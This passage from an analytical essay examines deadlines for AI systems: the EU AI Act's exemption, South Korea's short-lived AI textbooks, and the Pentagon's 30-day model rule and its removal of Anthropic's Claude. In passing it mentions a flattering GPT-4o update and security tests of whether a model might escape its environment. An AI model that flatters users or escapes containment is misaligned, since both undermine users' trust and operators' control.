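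Legislators could remove most of the reward by giving the exemption an end date, as they did for general-purpose models. If Vesterlund had to comply by December 2029, launching early would save it two years of compliance work but not the €300,000. It would also have less reason to put off the new ranking method, since the cost would be only six months away.

The discouragement of upgrades is still a prediction. The first cut-off is a year away, so no exempt company has yet had to choose between a better design and its exemption. Early launches could appear sooner, and companies that expected the original cut-off may already have hurried products out in the first half of 2026. Researchers could check by counting launches month by month, as Carpenter's team did with drug approvals, and looking for a peak before the cut-off and a dip after it. The EU's public register of high-risk systems may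 not help much, because exempt providers don't have to register. Researchers would need sales records or product announcements, and a comparison with launches outside Europe to rule out an ordinary busy season.

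## Adoption deadlines: South Korea's AI textbooks and the Pentagon's 30-day rule

An adoption deadline sets when people must begin using a system, unlike the AI Act's deadlines, which set when companies must begin safety work. South Korea's education ministry set an adoption deadline for schools, and the US defense secretary has set several deadlines for the armed forces, including one to stop using a model his staff already relied on.

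### South Korea's date of March 2025

In February 2023 South Korea's education ministry announced a plan to bring AI into public schools, with AI textbooks as a central part, according to the World Bank's *Teachers are leading an AI revolution in Korean classrooms*. President Yoon Suk Yeol championed the plan. The ministry scheduled the first textbooks for March 2025, the start of a school year.

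The software was supposed to track how each pupil learned and respond immediately. According to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *South Korea slows down on AI education*, weaker pupils would get extra help and stronger ones harder material. The ministry also hoped to narrow the gap between richer and poorer children.

A printed textbook in South Korea normally gets about 18 months of development, nine months of official review and six months for schools to prepare. The AI textbooks got about 12, three and three, for a total of 18 months instead of 33. The review was cut by the largest proportion, although reviewers of an AI textbook have to check the software as well as the text.

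The review was short, but The Korea Times (2024) reported that the ministry approved only 76 of the 146 textbooks that publishers submitted. Schools could start looking at the approved books in December 2024, three months before term.

Breezeinflow, a small news site, lists a pilot in primary schools in spring 2024, but it can't have tested the finished product because the ministry didn't complete its review until more than six months later. In December 2024, a teacher told The Asia Business Daily that colleagues were being trained without the actual textbooks. Training could have used them only if it had started later or the books had been ready sooner. Money wasn't the obstacle, since the ministry had set aside $760 million over three years to train teachers in digital technology, according to the World Education Blog's *AI textbooks to arrive in Korea* (2025).

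The ministry responded to criticism mostly by scaling back the launch. It dropped the planned textbooks for Korean and home economics and delayed those for science and social studies until 2027. In January 2025 it let schools decide whether to use the books in the first year. The maths, English and computing textbooks launched in March for a few year groups. The smaller launch exposed fewer pupils to any faults, but it gave publishers no extra time to correct the remaining books.

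### One semester in class

Students, teachers and parents complained about factual errors, privacy risks, more screen time and heavier workloads, according to a Rest of World report republished by Scroll.in. One student, Ko, found it hard to concentrate while working alone on a laptop and said the lessons weren't tailored to Ko's level, although this was the software's main purpose. According to Breezeinflow, unreliable devices and network failures left teachers handling technical problems and made some classes return to print.

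These reports show that the faults existed, but not how common they were. Nobody seems to have published a count of errors per book, or compared the AI textbooks with new printed ones, which also contain mistakes. Journalists can also find people who are angry about a product more easily than people who quietly use it.

The number of schools that used the books is a better measure of what schools thought of them. Roughly a third used at least one AI textbook in the first semester. In August 2025 the National Assembly legally reclassified the books from textbooks to supplementary material, which each school may use or ignore. About half of the schools that had used them then stopped.

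The government had spent more than 1.2 trillion won (about £650 million) and publishers another 800 billion won, according to Privacy International's *AI-powered textbooks fail to make the grade in South Korea*. The publishers had invested assuming their products would be official textbooks, so they lost heavily when that status ended after one semester.

### Haste, principle and politics

South Korea's AI textbooks were already a political issue before any pupil had opened one. Futurism's *Textbook Case* calls the programme a catastrophe that ended after four months, which makes it sound as though the textbooks were removed simply because they were bad.

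| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 November 2024 | The National Assembly's education committee votes to reclassify the books as supplementary material |
| 3 December 2024 | Yoon declares martial law, and the Assembly impeaches him 11 days later |
| 26 December 2024 | The full Assembly passes the reclassification bill |
| 21 January 2025 | The acting president vetoes it |
| March 2025 | Schools start using the books |
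| 3 June 2025 | Lee Jae-myung, from the party that opposed the books, wins the presidency |
| 4 August 2025 | The Assembly passes the reclassification again, and no veto follows |

The Assembly voted to remove the AI books' textbook status in December 2024, and only a veto stopped it. The change of government therefore explains why the books lost that status in August 2025. Problems in the classroom can't explain the first vote, which came before schools used the books, though they made the second vote easier to defend.

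Some opponents objected to the idea of AI textbooks rather than to the timing. A 2024 workshop at the Internet Governance Forum, a UN-backed conference on internet policy, argued that children's privacy and security should come first in developing the textbooks. Parents who think children already spend too much time on screens would have objected even if the textbooks had been perfect and released in 2028.

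The table sorts the complaints by whether another year would probably have helped. The judgements in the right-hand column are inferences from the timetable, not findings.

| Complaint | Would another year have helped? |
|---|---|
| Factual errors and software faults | Yes, because a longer review and a trial of the finished books would have caught many |
| Failing devices and networks | Yes, if the ministry had used the year to test them in schools |
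| Unprepared teachers | Yes, because they could have trained with the real books |
| Lessons that didn't suit the pupil's level | Partly, since the software may need data from real lessons to improve |
| Risks to children's data | Partly, because better security reduces the risk but the books still collect the data |
| Screen time | No |

Haste is therefore a good explanation for many of the faults, but not for the loss of textbook status. It probably also deprived the programme of the support it needed to survive the election. Two thirds of schools stayed out even while the books had full status, and a year of good results from a few hundred schools would have given the ministry a much better answer to its opponents. Lee Bohm, a doctoral researcher at Cambridge, similarly told Rest of World that schools should pilot AI first.

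### Hegseth's memorandum

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first". His memorandum sets out an AI strategy for the Department of War, the name President Trump gave the Defense Department in a 2025 executive order.

Hegseth complains that the department can't work with models that are "months or years old". He directs its Chief Digital and AI Office to agree a delivery schedule with AI companies that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release", which will be "a primary procurement criterion" for models. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026), an analysis for the defence industry, singles out the demand as striking.

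The "30-day rule" is looser than its name suggests. "Enables" requires the office to make fast deployment possible, not to install every new model. Hegseth doesn't define "latest models" or set a penalty for missing the deadline. The purchasing criterion is stronger, because a company that needs ten weeks to adapt and test a model for military use would look worse than one that promises to do it in four.

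The developer also chooses when the 30 days begin, because they run from a model's public release. If a developer offers a model only to selected partners, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, the 30 days never begin.

Hegseth justifies the hurry by claiming that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He offers no evidence for this, and the department should have made clear what he means by "alignment". AI researchers use the word for whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended. If Hegseth means that, he accepts in advance that soldiers will use models that may not follow instructions. But the claim appears in a paragraph about learning speed and adoption rates, so he could also mean agreement among the department's many offices. In that case he is only telling officials not to wait until everybody agrees, which is ordinary management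 advice.

### Testing as a "blocker"

A later paragraph requires officials to eliminate "blockers". Critics have good reason to worry about the list that follows, which covers data sharing, hiring, contracting, "test and evaluation and certification", and authorisations to operate (the formal approvals software needs before it can run on a military network).

The sentence is ambiguous. Hegseth writes of blockers *to* these activities, so he might want to remove whatever slows testing, such as a shortage of testers or duplicate paperwork. But he ends the list with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which implies that testing is itself one of the policies that slow fielding. A speech quoted by Air University has the same ambiguity. In it, Hegseth said that barriers to testing and the other activities were "now treated as operational risks" and that "we are blowing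 up these barriers".

The Pentagon's monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. Congress has written some AI requirements into law, including a framework for AI cybersecurity in the defence act for 2026, and the board can't waive those. But much of the detail of military testing comes from the department's own directives and manuals, which the board can waive.

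Waiving a requirement can save time and lose nothing, for example when two offices demand the same security test. But the board's purpose is to remove barriers, so a tester who thinks a requirement should stay has to persuade people whose job is to waive it. The memorandum doesn't require the board to publish its waivers, so outsiders can't tell whether a waiver removed a duplicate requirement or a necessary test.

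The memorandum's measures also favour speed. Each leading project has targets for how quickly it deploys, and officials report on them every month. The AI office ranks a larger group of projects "by speed and impact", and future funding depends mainly on how much people use a system and how much it helps their mission. Hegseth doesn't ask anyone to count wrong answers or near misses, so delays are easier to see than mistakes, as in the FDA's drug reviews.

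Other parts of the strategy would make mistakes easier to correct. Hegseth requires systems built from replaceable parts, so the department can swap one model for another, and he wants users' feedback within days. He also orders benchmarks, due within 90 days, to measure whether models answer objectively. Dalton, a critic quoted in the R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, called that deadline "unrealistic for such a fundamentally difficult challenge".

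### The case for speed

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, defended the strategy in GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, claiming that "Speed defines victory in the AI era". The argument is strong for some uses. A team defending military networks with last year's model against attackers using this year's is at a disadvantage every day it waits. Waiting can also leave a known fault in use, because developers often fix faults in the next version.

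That argument is much weaker for filling in travel forms, where an old model wastes a few minutes of the user's time. Newer models also aren't better at everything. OpenAI's flattering update of GPT-4o was the latest version when it appeared, and Xu and Wu found reliable regressions in every upgrade they tested. A department that installs each model within a month will get the new faults along with the improvements.

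According to Defense One (2026), the Biden administration's 2023 strategy also emphasised rapid adoption of commercial frontier models, and the new strategy mainly adds more specific ways to achieve it.

In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*, an expert named Withers says such tools are "not yet fully reliable" and that users may be overconfident in them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* finds important gaps in how the military tests AI and proposes making safety benchmarks a formal part of the process. That proposal is compatible with a short deadline, because a fixed set of benchmarks is quicker to run than a test designed for each model.

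### Has the Pentagon met the 30 days?

The best-documented case took much longer. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for using commercial AI models in unclassified work, opened on 9 December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini. On 9 February 2026, a month after Hegseth's memorandum, OpenAI announced in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) that ChatGPT would join. In June, OpenAI expected to launch in early July if the certification came through, according to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT set to join Pentagon’s GenAI.mil platform*. ChatGPT and xAI's Grok both went live on 31 August, 203 days after OpenAI's announcement, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.

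Security testing accounts for much of that time. Tucker (2026) writes in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that the launch followed months of testing. In the copy of the article on Nextgov, a former defence official explains that the Defense Information Systems Agency builds the environment in which the model runs, while the National Security Agency looks for ways that attackers might get in or the model might get out. The testing led to approval for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified information.

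So the memorandum didn't abolish testing, at least in this case. When testing conflicted with the political wish for speed, testing took priority, and the launch slipped by almost two months from July. But these are security tests, which show whether data might leak, not whether a model gets a fuel calculation right or invents a regulation.

The time ChatGPT took to reach the platform doesn't show that the Pentagon broke the rule, because ChatGPT was a new product there, and approving a product for the first time takes longer than replacing one approved version with the next. Hegseth's 30-day limit applies to the newest models, so compliance should be measured by the gap between each model's public release and its arrival on military systems. The Pentagon hasn't published those gaps, so nobody can check an official's claim to Vincent that the department was "moving at wartime speed".

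The deadlines for staff were firmer than the one for models. Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026) reports that a January Navy memorandum ordered all Navy organisations to move to GenAI.mil by 30 April. That was four months before the platform offered an alternative to Gemini. The platform's launch had been abrupt. Workers saw a pop-up reading "I want YOU to use AI", and some had never heard of the project, according to earlier reporting recounted by Fortune (2026).

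By July, GenAI.mil had 1.7 million users among about 3 million eligible people, and they had built more than 100,000 custom AI agents, according to Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*. As an example of the benefits, the department told Congress that nine writers at the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had used the platform to produce a complete exercise order in six weeks, work that normally takes a much larger staff six to nine months. That is an impressive saving if the order was as good as usual, but the department didn't report its quality. User numbers are also weak evidence of usefulness when commanders have ordered people to switch.

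### Thirty days against a year

Military certification normally takes far longer than a month. In *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Military Times, Joe Saunders, who runs the security contractor RunSafe, estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system on classified or military networks could take 12 to 18 months. This is one contractor's estimate, and it covers whole systems, of which the model is only a part. Even so, faster paperwork alone could not close the gap between his figure and Hegseth's 30 days.

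A year is too long to spend certifying models that change this quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July 2026, GPT-6 Astra from 3 September and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, an average of about 65 days apart. At that rate, a model that takes a year to certify is five versions behind when soldiers first use it. A model certified within 30 days is still the newest, and remains so for about five more weeks.

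The department can't test a model for a full year and still deploy it while it's the newest. It could, however, spend the year certifying everything around the model, such as the network, the access controls and the limits on what an agent may do. It would then settle on a fixed set of tests that every new model has to pass, much as the FDA lets device makers agree on upgrades with it in advance. Thirty days is enough to run those tests if they already exist. For models covered by Trump's June order, government testers may also get access up to 30 days before release.

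This approach would still miss faults that appear only after months of use, so the department would also need a rollback plan. Hegseth's demand for replaceable parts makes rollback technically easier, but he doesn't ask for a rollback plan.

Officials are also trying to speed up the paperwork. Cameron Stanley, who heads the AI office, said the department was piloting AI agents to write some of the documents needed for an authorisation to operate. This could save weeks without removing any tests. But the agents could also produce fluent descriptions of safeguards that nobody has checked, so reviewers would need to use some of the time saved to verify the documents.

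### The order to remove Claude

Hegseth's memorandum also told officials to use models free of company rules that might limit lawful military uses. Anthropic had two such rules for Claude, the first AI model approved for classified military networks. They prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The company and the Pentagon had been arguing about Anthropic's terms since September 2025.

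On 27 February 2026, after Anthropic refused to give way, President Trump told every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using its technology, as quoted in Nextgov's *Trump directs government to 'immediately cease' using Anthropic technology* (2026). Most agencies had to do so at once, while the Pentagon got six months to stop, according to PBS. In early March Hegseth formally named the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government usually applies to foreign adversaries.

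For users, this was a forced retirement, though an unusual one because the provider wanted to keep serving the model and the customer's own leaders set the date. The military had six months, which is as long as the notice OpenAI promises for generally available models and therefore reasonable by commercial standards. Civilian staff had much less time. FedScoop found that the Commerce Department was using Claude for analytical reports and a national laboratory was trying it for programming.

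Contractors had 180 days to certify that they had stopped using Anthropic's products in military work. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic can still be used by Trump’s Pentagon*, an internal memo allowed exemptions only for critical operations with no alternative, and directed units to start with the most sensitive systems, including those for nuclear weapons. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, expected "a flurry of waiver requests" because few companies can be certain that no one in their supply chain uses Claude.

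Military Times reported that in March some staff were already searching large datasets by hand in Excel, a task they had previously given to Claude. Developers stood to lose agents they had built. Palantir had to rebuild parts of its Maven software, which supports intelligence analysis and targeting. Some people delayed, and the chief information officer of one agency planned to go slowly in the hope of a settlement before the deadline. Kim's study found that software developers often put off moving from a model until it is no longer available. In this case there was another reason to delay, because the order might be withdrawn before Claude was removed.

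By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved, that Maven had finished moving months earlier, and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). The six months had run out by then, so the department missed its own deadline by weeks.

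That pace is hard to reconcile with Saunders's estimate of 12 to 18 months. He may have been too pessimistic, or the replacements may already have had some of the approvals they needed, which would have legitimately shortened the work. Officials may also have waived tests to meet the date, which is the most important possibility for software used in targeting. The Pentagon has published nothing that shows which explanation is right.

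Michael called the change "great" and said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than either. In March, an IT contractor had called Claude "the best" and complained that Grok often answered the same question inconsistently. Both accounts are anecdotes, and Michael was defending his own department's decision. Another official told Vincent that Claude at home did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed limits on GenAI.mil, such as having no API access or link to email, so the comparison is weak evidence about the models.

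Michael's better argument was that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute. Any provider can retire a model, fall behind or quarrel with its customer. A department that had kept two approved models from the start could have obeyed the same order with far less disruption.

### Two courts, two answers

According to The Vanguard's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, struck down one designation and found that the government had violated the company's right to free speech. She wrote that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" and had no basis for believing it would sabotage its model.

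On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the law depends on what a company does, not why, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, the judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the model would refuse a task the military considered necessary. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law didn't cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

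The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work. The September ruling doesn't bar the rest of the government from using it, and Lin's ruling remained in effect. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision when he wrote on 20 November.

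Neither case stopped the removal of Claude. Lin temporarily blocked one designation in late March, but the appeals court declined to suspend the other in April, so the Pentagon could continue the removal. By the time Lin ruled in August, six months after Trump's order, Maven no longer used Claude. A final victory for Anthropic would let the Pentagon buy Claude again but wouldn't restore the agents and workflows that staff had already rebuilt for other models. A court's early decision on whether to suspend a forced retirement can therefore matter more than the final judgment.

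### A mandate that seems to have worked

Evidence from ordinary software work is more favourable to adoption deadlines. In a July 2026 study, He and colleagues followed 802 developers whose workplace required them to adopt AI. The developers produced about twice as many code changes, and the share that coworkers later undid did not rise, which suggests that compulsory adoption does not always lead to careless work.

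Even if the share of changes that are reverted stays the same, the total rises with output, and the total is what affects customers. If a company makes 1,000 changes a month and reverts 2% of them, it has 20 bad changes a month. If its output doubles, it has 40.

Reverts also capture only one kind of failure. Programmers often fix a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one, and a security flaw can go unnoticed for years. If the same reviewers have twice as many changes to read, they may notice fewer faults, and the revert rate would look good because people were checking less. Better measures would include the number of incidents that reach customers, the time spent on repairs, and the flaws found by an independent audit of changes made before and after the mandate. The number of changes also doesn't show how much useful software the developers finished, since one feature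 can arrive as two large changes or ten small ones.

Software developers could also handle a mandate more easily than most, because they usually test a change before release, have a colleague review it, and can undo it in minutes. Korean teachers had no finished textbook to test before term, and they couldn't undo a semester's teaching if the textbook worked badly.
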